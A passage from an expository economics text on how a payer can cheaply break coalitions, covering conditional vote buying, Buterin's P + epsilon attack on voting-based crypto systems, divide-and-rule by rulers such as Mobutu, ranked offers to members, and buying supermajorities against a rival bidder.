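Dal Bó also considers voters who dislike voting yes, because of their conscience or because the people they represent will punish them for it. Suppose voting yes is as bad for each voter as losing 3, on top of the 10 each loses if the measure passes. The developer must then cover the 3 even when that voter's vote doesn't change the result, so the price of the cheapest successful offer rises from zero to about 9. This is still less than a third of the harm the sale alone does to the neighbours.

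Zero is not always the lowest price. Dal Bó assumes that money passes only from the developer to the neighbours. In Segal's more general model, a payer who can make each deal depend on the other members' messages brings about the outcome with the largest total value by threatening anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. If the developer had that power and could also collect money, she might do better to abandon a project worth less than 30 and charge the neighbours nearly 10 each for abandoning it.

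### The P + epsilon attack

A similar promise can corrupt a vote in which the voters don't care about the outcome. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system for establishing facts without a trusted authority. Its users vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, P. Each user expects the others to vote honestly, and so has a reason to vote honestly too.

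Suppose the statement is false and P is 10. An attacker promises to pay 11 to everyone who votes "true" if the majority votes "false", and nothing if the majority votes "true". The extra 1 is the epsilon, which could be much smaller.

| How most others vote | Payoff from voting "false" | Payoff from voting "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 10 | 11 |
| "True" | 0 | 10 |

Voting "true" is better in both rows. If everyone does so, "true" becomes the majority answer, the system pays its usual rewards, and the attacker pays nothing. Dal Bó's developer insures each voter against casting the deciding vote, whereas this attacker insures each voter against the attack failing, so even users who are sure it will fail do better by joining it. The voters lose nothing compared with voting honestly, but the attack harms whoever relies on the answer.

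In one of several defences Buterin considered, voters try to exploit the attacker by having 51 percent vote honestly and 49 percent take the bribe. The honest answer would win and the attacker would have to pay. But each honest voter earns 10 while each bribed voter earns 11, so honest voters would switch until the bribed side became the majority and the attacker no longer had to pay.

Each round of voting could also decide who deserves a reward for the previous round. In theory, the attacker would then have to corrupt every future round too. But an attacker who actually paid for one distant round would give voters a reason to cooperate in all the rounds leading up to it, so corrupting thousands of rounds would cost little more than corrupting one.

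Buterin preferred a simpler scheme by Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down large deposits that those in the minority can lose when the vote is close. The attack still works, but the attacker has to promise more than the deposit instead of slightly more than the reward. The attacker must therefore be able to show more money, though a successful attacker still doesn't spend it.

Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin. Its miners, who compete to add blocks to a shared record of payments, then earned 25 bitcoins for each block on the winning branch of the record and nothing for a block on a losing branch. An attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoins for each block on its own branch if that branch lost. Every miner would then do better on the attacker's branch, so it would win and the attacker would owe nothing. Buterin added that the attacker should cheat many people at once, so that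 no single victim had a strong reason to fight back. Bitcoin had survived despite this flaw, and Buterin suggested that there might be enough altruistic miners to leave an attacker unsure of success.

### What members have to know and believe

A payer can break a coalition for free with sequential offers only if members believe that it would keep paying after a setback. When the seller needs seven customers, the first one signs for nothing because she is certain that refusing would change nothing. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that refusing would eventually bring in the rival, she will want 1.40 to sign, which is well above zero but only a tenth of her loss.

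The more members the payer can spare, the less the exact numbers matter. With an N* of 9, raising each customer's loss from 14 to 15 saves the coalition, because the seller would have to pay seven customers 15 each, or 105, to gain 100. With an N* of 7, the customers would still sign for nothing even if each stood to lose 24.

The model also assumes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on. Each customer has to predict how later customers will answer, and how those customers will predict the answers of the ones after them. For 1,000 members this takes 182 steps of the formula, which few people would attempt.

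Coalition members may also reach the same conclusion simply by assuming that the payer will get enough of the others. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa suggests that he tried to make jurors believe he had already bought the jury. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that, in laboratory markets, sellers who made sequential offers excluded rivals significantly more often than those who made simultaneous offers.

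Conditional offers require less reasoning from members, because each of the three neighbours only has to understand their own offer. The developer doesn't need exact figures either. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) shows that a developer who knows only the most a voter could lose can promise more than that, since she doesn't expect to pay it. But such terms are unusual, and Dal Bó concedes that they may provoke more negotiation and argument than a plain bribe.

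The neighbours have to trust the promise. If they think there is less than about a 91 percent chance that the developer would pay the 11, a pivotal yes vote is worth less than the 10 it costs, so voting yes is no longer the best choice in every case. If one neighbour votes yes and the other two vote no, neither of the two gains by switching, so the neighbours can defeat the sale by agreeing on who votes which way. The developer could promise more to make up for their doubts, but a larger promise may be harder to believe. Buterin's attacker has several ways to make a promise credible, such as relying on its reputation, having a trusted third party hold the money, or writing an Ethereum contract, a program that pays out automatically.

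Voters might also ignore promises that add up to more than the payer stands to gain. Dal Bó finds that this limit often fails to protect them. If all the offers are public and the developer's gain exceeds the combined loss of just two neighbours, here 20, she can design offers that win approval for almost nothing. Because she can afford to pay the members she needs, she doesn't have to, as with the seller who could have spent 98 to gain 100.

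A payer trying to break a coalition does better if members think it is rich and has a great deal at stake, whereas a buyer in ordinary trade tries to hide how much she wants something. Resistance looks hopeless against such a payer. But models of sequential offers, including Segal and Whinston's and Genicot and Ray's, generally give the payer all the bargaining power. *Hold Up* considers members who have some bargaining power too. If they have enough, and the payer is willing to spend enough, a member may do better to hold out for a higher price, even when each new deal leaves those who have not yet signed worse off.

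## How does a ruler keep citizens from uniting?

Unlike a monopolist, which has to pay for exclusive contracts out of its own profits, a ruler can take money from some citizens and use it to pay the others not to resist, even though all of them together could stop him.

Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, asked how a state can credibly commit to not confiscating its citizens' wealth. His model has a ruler (the payer) and two groups of citizens (the members). The ruler can rob either group unless the other helps it resist, so he needs to win over only one of them (N = 2, N* = 1).

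### Robbing one group and paying the other

In Cason and Mui's version of the model, a ruler who leaves both groups alone gets 6, and each group gets 8. If he attacks one group, the victim loses 6. Half of that is wasted, and the ruler takes the other 3 but gives 1 of it to the other group, the beneficiary. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance succeeds. The attack fails only if both groups resist, and the ruler then gets nothing.

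| | Ruler | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler leaves both groups alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He attacks one group and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the victim resists, the beneficiary gets 7 by also resisting and 9 by staying out. If the victim gives up, the beneficiary gets 8 by resisting and 9 by staying out. The beneficiary therefore stays out in either case. The victim can foresee this and gives up, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler ends up 2 better off, while the three parties together lose 3.

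The beneficiary would stay out even if the ruler merely spared it and kept the whole 3, because joining the resistance would reduce its payoff from 8 to 7. The side payment matters when the beneficiary has some other reason to resist, such as sympathy for the victim or a fear of being next.

The ruler could also attack both groups at once. If they gave in, he would get 12 and each group would be left with 2. But the groups would face a stag hunt, in which each does better by resisting if it thinks the chance that the other will resist is more than one in six. Attacking one group guarantees the ruler 8, so he should attack both only if he thinks the chance of joint resistance is below one in three.

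If the ruler and the two groups play the game only once, the ruler never leaves both groups alone in equilibrium, even though leaving both alone would give the largest total payoff. Letting the groups talk doesn't change this as long as each cares only about its own payoff, because a group that benefits from the ruler's offer would do better by breaking any promise to resist.

Like Ben and Cal, the victim has reason to outbid the payer. But the beneficiary would have to trust the victim to pay after the fight, because the ruler's courts are unlikely to enforce a contract to resist him.

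### Agreeing on what to resist

Weingast's remedy depends on the game being repeated. In Cason and Mui's restatement, each group resists every attack on either group as long as the other has always done the same. If one group ever fails to resist an attack, the other never helps it again, and the ruler attacks both groups in every later round.

A beneficiary that stands by now gets 9 in this round and 2 in every later one. If it resists, it gets 7 in this round and 8 in every later one, because the ruler goes back to leaving both groups alone. It therefore gives up 2 now to gain 6 in each later round. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, a fraction that economists call the *discount factor*. Resisting is worthwhile if

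6δ / (1 − δ) > 2,

which is true whenever δ is greater than 1/4. Only a very impatient group would then stand by. The ruler expects any attack to fail, so he doesn't attack.

However, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler attacks the same group in every round, and the groups resist together only if he attacks both at once. The group he doesn't attack gets 9 a round, more than the 8 it would get if he left everyone alone. Repetition therefore makes it possible to restrain the ruler, but only if the groups expect each other to resist.

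Citizens also have to agree on what counts as an attack. One group may see a new tax or a ban on a religious service as an outrage, while the other sees it as ordinary government. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) describes protecting rights as a coordination problem that citizens find hard to solve on their own because their situations differ. A constitution or an *elite pact*, which is an agreement between the leaders of rival groups, can help by setting limits in advance. If both groups will resist any breach, the limits are *self-enforcing*, meaning the ruler keeps to them out of self-interest.

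A written limit therefore works only if it changes what each group expects the other to do. Hadfield and Weingast extend this idea to legal order in general in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014). In their account, ordinary people can enforce rules by refusing to cooperate with offenders or damaging their reputations. To do this together, people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and it must be stable, open, general and clear.

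According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, a self-enforcing constitution has to set sufficiently clear public limits on the ruler, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and advance the interests of all politically important groups. The last condition matters for divide-and-rule offers because a group that gains nothing from the constitution has little reason to defend it, so the ruler can recruit that group with a small offer.

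### The Glorious Revolution

Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. He revoked the charters of many towns where they were strong and put his own supporters in control. The Tories, who supported the Crown, gained from this and did not defend the Whigs.

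James became king in 1685 with Tory support but soon turned on the Tories as well. He removed many of them from local office and promoted Catholics in the army and the universities. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited James's Protestant son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene, and James fled. Unlike Charles, who had attacked one party while rewarding the other, James attacked both and met joint resistance.

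The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed acts the Crown must not commit, including suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. The two parties still disagreed about a great deal, but they now had a common list of acts to resist. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often emerge from crises like this one. A crisis can give the former beneficiary its own reason to resist, which a promise from the former victim could not.

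Historians and economists disagree about what the Glorious Revolution achieved. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argued that the winners created the new institutions to secure property rights and end confiscation by the government. Critics, whose replies Cox (2012) summarizes in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox still considers the Revolution a turning point, but because of different reforms.

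Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, used data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to study how coalitions formed and broke apart over three issues, including religion. He concludes that the settlement did less to secure property rights than to create a solid coalition of elites who largely agreed on all three issues. This is closer to Weingast's 1997 model than to the 1989 argument, since the model requires only that the groups stay united. However, one revolution cannot prove that the agreed limits restrained later rulers, because those rulers also depended on Parliament for money.

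### A ruler who punishes resistance

In Weingast's remedy, the ruler attacks both groups after one of them has stood by, so he punishes the group that helped him. Cason and Mui object that a ruler can also use repeated interactions to reward a beneficiary that stands by and punish one that resists.

Suppose the ruler attacks group A and pays group B. If B stays out, he does the same in the next round, and B keeps getting 9. If B resists, he attacks B in the next round and pays A. He gives up only if A also resists when it is the group being paid.

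B can therefore get at most 8 a round in the long run by resisting, and it risks getting 2. If B cares only about its own payoff, it never resists, however patient it is.

Some groups might dislike the ruler's conduct enough to prefer a payoff of 8 with the ruler restrained to a payoff of 9 as his accomplice. Even then, B should resist only if it is patient and thinks A probably feels the same. If A cares only about itself, it will accept B's help in the first round and abandon B in the second. Leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments often turned on beneficiaries who had resisted them.

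This threat works only if the ruler can tell who resisted. Private messages between the groups are safer than open resistance because he can't punish people for messages he doesn't see. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have reason to monitor what citizens tell each other, and cite a rule requiring users of Chinese microblogs to register under their real names. Even clubs and religious meetings with no political purpose may threaten a ruler, because people who meet regularly learn whom they can trust.

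### A payment that the ruler never makes

In Weingast's model, one group gains from the ruler's attack on the other. But some rulers seem to impoverish almost everyone and still stay in power for decades. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) explains how such a *kleptocrat*, who governs mainly to enrich himself, can survive without any group on his side.

In the model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers and may also receive foreign aid and income from natural resources. In each period he announces his taxes, and either group may then propose to remove him. If one does, he can make a new offer before the other group replies. If the other group agrees to remove him, the country becomes a democracy permanently, and the two groups pay no taxes and share the resource income equally. If it refuses, the ruler's new offer applies for that period, and his usual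 taxes return in the next.

Suppose each group gains 8 per period from its work, net of effort, when it pays no tax. A tax of 50 percent raises the most revenue. At that rate people work less, each group gains only 2, and the ruler collects 4 from each. He also gets 2 per period in foreign aid, which would stop if he fell. He spends the total of 10 on himself.

If group A proposes to remove the ruler, he can cancel B's tax and give B the aid and the 4 he collects from A. B would get 14 in that period and 2 in every later one. If B agreed to remove him, it would get 8 in every period under democracy. With a discount factor of 0.45, the ruler's offer is worth about 15.6 to B and democracy about 14.5, so B would keep him in power.

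A foresees this and makes no proposal, so the ruler goes on taxing both groups at 50 percent. He stays in control because he could pay, but he never has to, just as the developer never had to pay the 11 he promised for a decisive vote.

He can do this because he makes the last offer and can treat the two groups differently. If he had to offer both groups the same terms, his most generous offer would be to cancel both taxes and split the aid. Each group would get 9 for one period and 2 afterwards, worth about 10.6 in all, and would prefer democracy.

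### What makes the ruler's threat work

The ruler can impose full taxes only if he could afford to win over whichever group would have to agree to his removal. The table shows what his largest possible offer and democracy would each be worth to that group under different conditions. The discount factor is 0.45 unless otherwise stated.

| | Ruler's best offer | Democracy | Can he keep taxing both groups at 50 percent? |
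|---|---|---|---|
| Aid of 2 | 15.6 | 14.5 | Yes |
| No aid | 13.6 | 14.5 | No |
| No aid, resource income of 2 | 15.6 | 16.4 | No |
| No aid, resource income of 20 | 33.6 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Aid of 2, discount factor of 0.6 | 17.0 | 20.0 | No |
| Aid of 2, both groups produce three times as much | 42.9 | 43.6 | No |
| Aid of 2, one group's untaxed work is worth 12 and the other's 4 (values for the richer group) | 18.5 | 21.8 | No |

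If a group is not willing to keep the ruler, he lowers his taxes until it just is. Without aid, for example, he has to cut both taxes from 50 to about 38 percent. He can then also threaten to raise the tax on any group that proposes to remove him, which he cannot do at 50 percent because he is already collecting as much as he can.

Foreign aid helps the ruler because he can offer it to the pivotal group, while a democracy would not receive it. Resource income helps him only if the discount factor is below one half, because he can offer one group all of it for a single period, while in a democracy that group would get half of it in every period. Acemoglu and colleagues think a discount factor that low may be realistic, since a period in the model can last much longer than a year.

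Short-sighted groups are easier to win over because they care more about one good period than about many years of democracy. If the groups are not too short-sighted, low productivity also helps the ruler, because it makes a given amount of aid larger compared with what people could earn without him.

Inequality between the groups makes the ruler's position harder. The richer group has more to gain from democracy, and he can raise less money by taxing the poorer one. In the example, he has to cut the richer group's taxes but can keep taxing the poorer group at the full rate. The abstract of the 2003 working paper states the opposite, but inequality constrains him in both the model and the paper's conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the result could reverse if the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed and then choose which one to buy off, since he would choose the poorer one.

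In the model, groups that are expensive to buy off can restrain politicians. This may explain why powerful cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius were able to do so, although they may also have had other sources of power.

### Mobutu's Congo

Acemoglu and colleagues' main example is Joseph Mobutu, later Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in a 1965 coup and ruled until 1997. During the 1970s, between 15 and 20 percent of the state's operating budget went directly to him, and by the early 1980s his fortune was estimated at $5 billion. By 1992, income per person was less than half what it had been at independence in 1960.

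He came from a small ethnic group and had few committed supporters, but he could reward or ruin almost anyone in public life. During the first decade of his regime, 29 of 212 leading officials went straight from their posts to prison, and he dismissed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. He also kept some high offices vacant, so he always had something to offer a possible opponent.

Nguza Karl-i-Bond's career shows how quickly Mobutu's treatment of someone could change. Nguza opposed Mobutu in the 1960s, then joined him and became foreign minister. In 1977 a court sentenced Nguza to death for treason, but by 1979 he was free and Mobutu had made him prime minister. By 1981 he was in exile, where he wrote a book about the regime. By 1985 he was back in favour as ambassador to the United States.

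The Congo under Mobutu met several of the model's conditions. The country was very poor and had large reserves of copper, diamonds and other minerals, and Mobutu received a great deal of foreign aid. It had about 200 ethnic groups, and no group or class was strong enough to stand up to him. He could not rely on repression alone, because he distrusted his army and kept it weak. When he needed an effective force he turned to Belgium and France, but he could not expect them to crush his opponents at home.

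But Mobutu's rule differs from the model in two ways. In the model nobody challenges the ruler, so he never pays anyone off, whereas Mobutu routinely paid and punished people. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that adding uncertainty to the model would produce some punishments. Mobutu also used these tactics mainly on individual politicians and officials, while the model is about large groups of producers, each acting as a single player.

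The conditions are not all necessary either. Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961 with little foreign aid and no great mineral wealth. But the country was poor and had no established elite able to oppose him. He kept signed, undated resignation letters from government employees, who sometimes arrived at work to find that he had filled in the date. He also controlled so much of the economy that about 60 percent of workers depended on him directly or indirectly for their jobs, which they could lose if they opposed him.

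### How a ruler differs from a monopolist

The monopolist lost money on each customer it paid and had to recover it from the others. Weingast's ruler takes 6 from the victim, wastes half of it, and still has three times as much as he gives the beneficiary. The beneficiary loses nothing when the attack succeeds, so the ruler doesn't have to compensate him for a loss.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the ruler would raise part of his bribe by taxing the group that proposed to remove him. A government can also take money from a whole group and return some of it to members who stay loyal. Citing Robert Bates's work on Africa, Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Ghana taxed cocoa growers heavily while subsidizing their seeds and fertilizer. Officials could choose which growers got the subsidies.

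The monopolist needs a customer's consent only once, because a signed contract binds her from then on, but a ruler needs the beneficiary to stay out of the resistance in every round. This gives citizens more chances to unite and the ruler more chances to punish those who try. No court can make him keep his promises. Partly for this reason, Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a ruler who answers to nobody can credibly recruit only limited support. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the ruler can win over a group only with what he gives it during the revolt, because everyone knows he will tax it again in the next period.

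## Which members does the payer buy, and how many?

The ten customers in the seller's market were identical, so it made no difference which seven the seller paid. Members of real groups usually differ in how much they gain from the resistance and how much they add to it, so the price of breaking the group depends on which members the payer compensates most fully. It also depends on whether anyone else can bid for them, because a payer that expects counter-offers may do best to buy more members than it needs.

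### A chain of offers

Suppose three fruit growers, Dan, Eve and Fay, sell through a cooperative, and a large buyer wants to buy from each of them separately. Each member of the cooperative gains 6 for every other member. Each therefore gains 12 while all three stay, and a grower left alone gains nothing.

The buyer makes all its offers at once and wants to be sure that all three members will leave. If it offers each the same amount, it has to pay just over 12 each, or just over 36 in all. At any lower price, they could all stay and be better off.

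The buyer can get the same result for half as much by making unequal, ranked offers, like those that could have divided Ada, Ben and Cal. It offers Dan 12, which is enough even if he expects Eve and Fay to stay. Eve can see that Dan will go, so staying would gain her at most 6, and the buyer offers her 6. Fay can see that both of them will go, so she leaves for a token sum. The total is 18. All three growers answer at the same time, so the ranking exists only in the buyer's calculations.

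Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied payers who cannot rely on members to settle on the outcome the payer prefers. Chan explains that in Segal's model, any offers certain to work must form a chain of this kind.

Segal also considered a payer who must make the same contracts available to everyone. When members become more willing to accept as others accept, this rule reduces the number of deals. For example, if breaking up the cooperative were worth 24 to the buyer, the buyer could afford the ranked offers but not the equal ones. When members become less willing to accept as others accept, the rule has little or no effect.

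*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) finds the same inequality in the best way to reward a team. Suppose two identical workers each need an expected gain of at least 6 to make working worthwhile. Their project has a 20 percent chance of success if neither works, 50 percent if one does and 100 percent if both do. For the first worker to work even if the other shirks, she needs a bonus of 20, paid if the project succeeds, because her effort would add only 30 percentage points. Once she is sure to work, her colleague's effort adds 50 points, so a bonus of 12 is enough for him. Equal bonuses would have to be 20 each to guarantee that both work.

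Winter shows that every worker must get a different reward if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each extra worker's effort adds more than the previous worker's. Tiny differences between workers can then decide who gets the large reward. If effort cost one worker 5.99 and the other 6.01, the cheapest scheme would still pay bonuses of about 20 and 12, with the larger going to the first worker.

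### Starting with the least committed

Now suppose Dan gains only 3 for every other grower in the cooperative, while Eve gains 6 and Fay gains 9. The three still gain 36 in total, but their order in the ranking now affects the price.

| Gain per fellow grower (Dan, Eve, Fay) | Offers | Dan | Eve | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | Equal | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 6, 6, 6 | Ranked, in any order | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
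| 3, 6, 9 | Equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3, 6, 9 | Ranked, least committed first | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 6, 9 | Ranked, most committed first | 0 | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The buyer must compensate the first grower in the ranking for losing two fellow growers, so it wants to put Dan first, since he minds that loss least. Fay loses 18, more than anyone else, and gets nothing. A rule requiring equal offers would also protect these growers less than it would protect identical growers. If the buyer offers everyone just over 6, Dan leaves, the same offer is then enough for Eve, and after she leaves it is enough for Fay.

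*Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) extends the calculation to groups in which a member may value each of the others differently. Its model is about recruiting participants to a project, such as shops to a mall, but the arithmetic is the same for paying members to leave a coalition. For each pair of members, the payer compares how much each would lose if the other left, and puts the one who would lose less first. This is because the payer must compensate the earlier member for losing the later one, but doesn't have to compensate the later member for losing the earlier one.

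Write wᵢ(j) for what member i gains from having member j in the resistance. If a single ranking fits all the comparisons, the lowest price of certain success is

the sum, over all pairs, of the smaller of wᵢ(j) and wⱼ(i).

For Dan, Eve and Fay this is 3 + 3 + 6, or 12. For three growers who each gain 6 it is 6 + 6 + 6, or 18. Bernstein and Winter conclude that, for a given total of mutual benefits, a coalition is cheaper to break when the benefits are more one-sided. If only one member of each pair gained from the other, the formula would give a price of zero.

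The comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every ranking then contradicts at least one comparison, and the payer picks the ranking that adds least to its costs. Bernstein and Winter note that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed essentially the same method in 1785 for ranking candidates in an election.

### What decides a member's rank

Chan derives the cheapest ranking for a wide class of cases, called *weighted potential games*. In these games, each member's gain or loss from changing sides equals that member's weight multiplied by the change in a single quantity shared by the whole group. In the cooperative, the shared quantity is the number of pairs of growers still in it, and the weights are 3, 6 and 9. If Eve, whose weight is 6, leaves while the other two stay, the number of pairs falls from three to one and she loses 12.

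Chan's payer ranks members from the lowest weight to the highest. A payment of 6 offsets the loss of two pairs if it goes to Dan, but only two thirds of a pair if it goes to Fay. The payer therefore relies most on low-weight members, because the same payment offsets the loss of more pairs for them.

The weight depends on different things in different cases. In Chan's network model, members benefit from those they are linked to, and lose these benefits if they leave. A member's weight is how much they value these benefits, divided by how important they are to the members they are linked to. The payer therefore starts with members who matter a lot to others but don't value the group much themselves.

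The number of links a member has does not affect the ranking. Suppose Eve works with both Dan and Fay, who don't work with each other, and each link is worth 6 to each of the two people it joins. If the buyer ranks Eve first, it must pay her 12 to leave, and Dan and Fay will then leave for nothing. If the buyer ranks Dan and Fay first, it must pay them 6 each, and Eve will then leave for nothing. Both plans cost 12. Eve's departure would do more damage, but she also gets more from the group, and the two effects cancel out.

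If Eve's presence were worth 12 to each of the others, while each of theirs was still worth 6 to her, ranking her first would cost 12 and ranking her last would cost 24. The buyer would then start with Eve because of her importance to each person, not her position. Chan's result assumes links run both ways. If Dan and Fay depended on Eve but she gained nothing from them, she would leave for a token sum.

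Members' importance no longer affects the ranking when the resistance produces a *public good*, which benefits people whether or not they contribute. Suppose Gil and Hana are campaigning to clean up a lake. Each unit of improvement is worth 1 to Gil and 2 to Hana, even if they leave the campaign. Together they can achieve 10 units, while Gil alone can achieve 4 and Hana alone 1.

If the payer ranks Gil first, his departure reduces the improvement from 10 units to 1, so he needs a payment of 9. Hana's departure then removes the last unit, so she needs 2, for a total of 11. If the payer ranks Hana first, she needs 12 and Gil needs 4, for a total of 16. If Hana could achieve 4 units alone and Gil only 1, the totals would be 14 with Gil first and 19 with Hana first. Ranking Gil first is 5 cheaper in both cases because he cares less about the lake.

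The saving is the same because Gil and Hana together achieve 5 units more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Whoever comes first in the ranking needs compensation for these 5 units, which are worth 5 to Gil and 10 to Hana. How much each could achieve alone affects the total price but not the saving.

Chan applies this result to vote buying and to an employer who rewards workers for not joining a union. A lobbyist should rank voters first if they care little about the outcome, or if they are poor and so value the money more. The employer should start with workers who earn low wages or who have little to gain from a union, perhaps because they are highly skilled. These are not necessarily the workers the union needs most.

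The ranking also depends on how the payer pays. In Chan's model, payments don't depend on what the other members do. Chan contrasts this with Halac, Kremer and Winter's model of raising capital, in which investors get paid only if the project succeeds. The amount of capital each investor has affects the ranking in that model, but would not in Chan's.

### Do unequal payments work better in practice?

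Ranked offers are the cheapest choice for a payer who insists on certainty, and Chan shows that they are also the cheapest for some less cautious payers. In the cooperative where everyone gains 6 per fellow grower, suppose the buyer offers each grower slightly more than 6. A grower who thinks each of the others is equally likely to stay or go expects to gain 6 by staying, and so leaves. These offers also cost about 18 in total, so a buyer who trusts the growers to reason this way saves nothing by making equal offers instead of ranked ones.

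The buyer can therefore offer the three members either 12, 6 and 0 or 6 each. Heijmans (2023) argues for equal offers and shows that modest, identical payments can be enough when members are slightly unsure of the payoffs, even if each member's best choice still depends on what the others do.

In *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, Heijmans and Suetens (2025) tested divide-and-conquer subsidies in the laboratory against equally expensive subsidies that made cooperation the better choice for someone unsure what the others would do. The second kind increased cooperation more effectively or at a lower cost. This suggests that ranked offers may work less well on real people than in theory, although the subsidies were meant to help people cooperate, not to break up a coalition.

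An earlier experiment was more favourable to unequal rewards. *Treating Equals Unequally*, by Goerg, Kube and Zultan, found that they can raise a team's productivity by making it easier to coordinate. According to Goerg's *What Kind of Reward Scheme Works Best to Induce High Effort*, unequal rewards seemed to work better when each worker's effort made the others' more valuable, and equal rewards when one worker's effort could replace another's. This fits Winter's result that completely unequal rewards are needed only under increasing returns.

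Both experiments compared equal and unequal payments, but they did not test whether payers rank members in the order that Bernstein and Winter or Chan predict. Bernstein and Winter point to evidence from shopping malls, which Gould and colleagues collected from contracts with more than 2,500 stores in 35 American malls. Large "anchor" stores attract customers for the smaller shops but gain little from them. The anchors occupied over 58 percent of the malls' rentable space and paid only 10 percent of the rent.

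The low rents that anchor stores pay fit the pairwise comparison, which predicts that the mall owner gives the best terms to the stores that others need most. But an anchor store could also get a low rent by bargaining for a share of the sales it brings to its neighbours. The low rents therefore support the general idea that such stores get better terms, but they can't show that mall owners use a ranked scheme.

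### Buying more members than the payer needs

The models so far have only one bidder. If someone else will pay members to stay in the coalition, the payer also has to keep the members it buys from being bought back. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that the cheapest way to do this is often to buy more votes than are needed to win.

Suppose a payer needs two votes on a committee of three, and a rival bidder would spend up to 6 to stop it. The payer makes its offers first, the rival replies, and each voter sides with whoever offers more. If the payer buys two voters, the rival needs to win back only one, so the payer must offer each of them 6, or 12 in all. If the payer buys all three, the rival has to win back two. The payer can then offer each voter 3, because any two would cost the rival 6, and it spends only 9.

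In general, suppose the payer needs N\* members, buys M of them and faces a rival who would spend W. The rival has to win back M − N\* + 1 members, so the payer spends

M × W / (M − N\* + 1).

If N\* is greater than 1, this falls as M rises, and the payer does best to buy everyone. A payer who needs every member has no spare members to buy and must offer each one the full W.

Buying everyone is no longer always cheapest if members dislike voting for the payer. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) considers a group of seven in which the payer needs four votes. The table uses the paper's figures for a rival who would spend 60. In the last column, each voter also needs 19.5 to make up for voting against their own preference.

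| Voters bought | Voters the rival must win back | Cost if voters are neutral | Cost if each needs an extra 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 240 | 318 |
| 5 | 2 | 150 | 247.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 120 | 237 |
| 7 | 4 | 105 | 241.5 |

A seventh voter would cost more than the payer would save on protecting the other six, so the payer stops at six. If the rival would spend only 12, four would be enough. The payer therefore buys a larger majority when the rival is richer, unless protecting that majority costs more than the payer stands to gain.

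The payer should also make every voter it buys equally expensive to win back. Otherwise the rival will target the cheapest, and the extra money spent on the rest is wasted. This can mean paying voters who already agree with the payer. In another of Fehrler and Schneider's examples, three of the seven voters favour the payer's side by 12.5, and the other four oppose it by 19.5. Against a rival who would spend 60, the payer does best to offer each of the three supporters 8 and three of the opponents about 39 each. Each of the six would then cost the rival about 20 to win back.

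When no rival can make a counteroffer, the payer doesn't need to spend money to keep its supporters. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that lobbyists who can target their offers pay the largest bribes to legislators who are slightly opposed to a change. Strong supporters will vote for the change anyway, and strong opponents cost too much to win over.

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the rival spends nothing if the payer can afford a secure majority. But because the rival could spend 6, the payer must spend 9 in the committee of three. The possibility of a counter-offer can therefore help protect a coalition, even if the rival never makes one.

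In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's account of when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* and explained that their result holds if the winner doesn't bribe every member of its coalition. The error does not affect the argument for buying extra votes.

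A more basic objection is that the rival may not act last. Groseclose and Snyder argue that defenders of the status quo often do act last, because a proposal for change has to survive their response. Fehrler and Schneider quote the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who see no reason why one side should have to wait for the other.

When both sides bid at once, the payer can offer less by accepting some risk of losing. In a small example, there are three neutral voters, the rival would spend 2, and offers must be whole numbers. If the rival moves second, the payer has to spend 5 to be certain of winning. If they move together, the payer's offers total only 2.25 on average, and it still wins at least 96 percent of the time.

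### How people bid in the laboratory

Fehrler and Schneider tested these predictions by having students play the two bidders, while a computer played the voters and always accepted the better deal, so the experiment tested how payers behave but not how members respond. In the seven-voter version, 82 people took turns making the first offers and replying to them.

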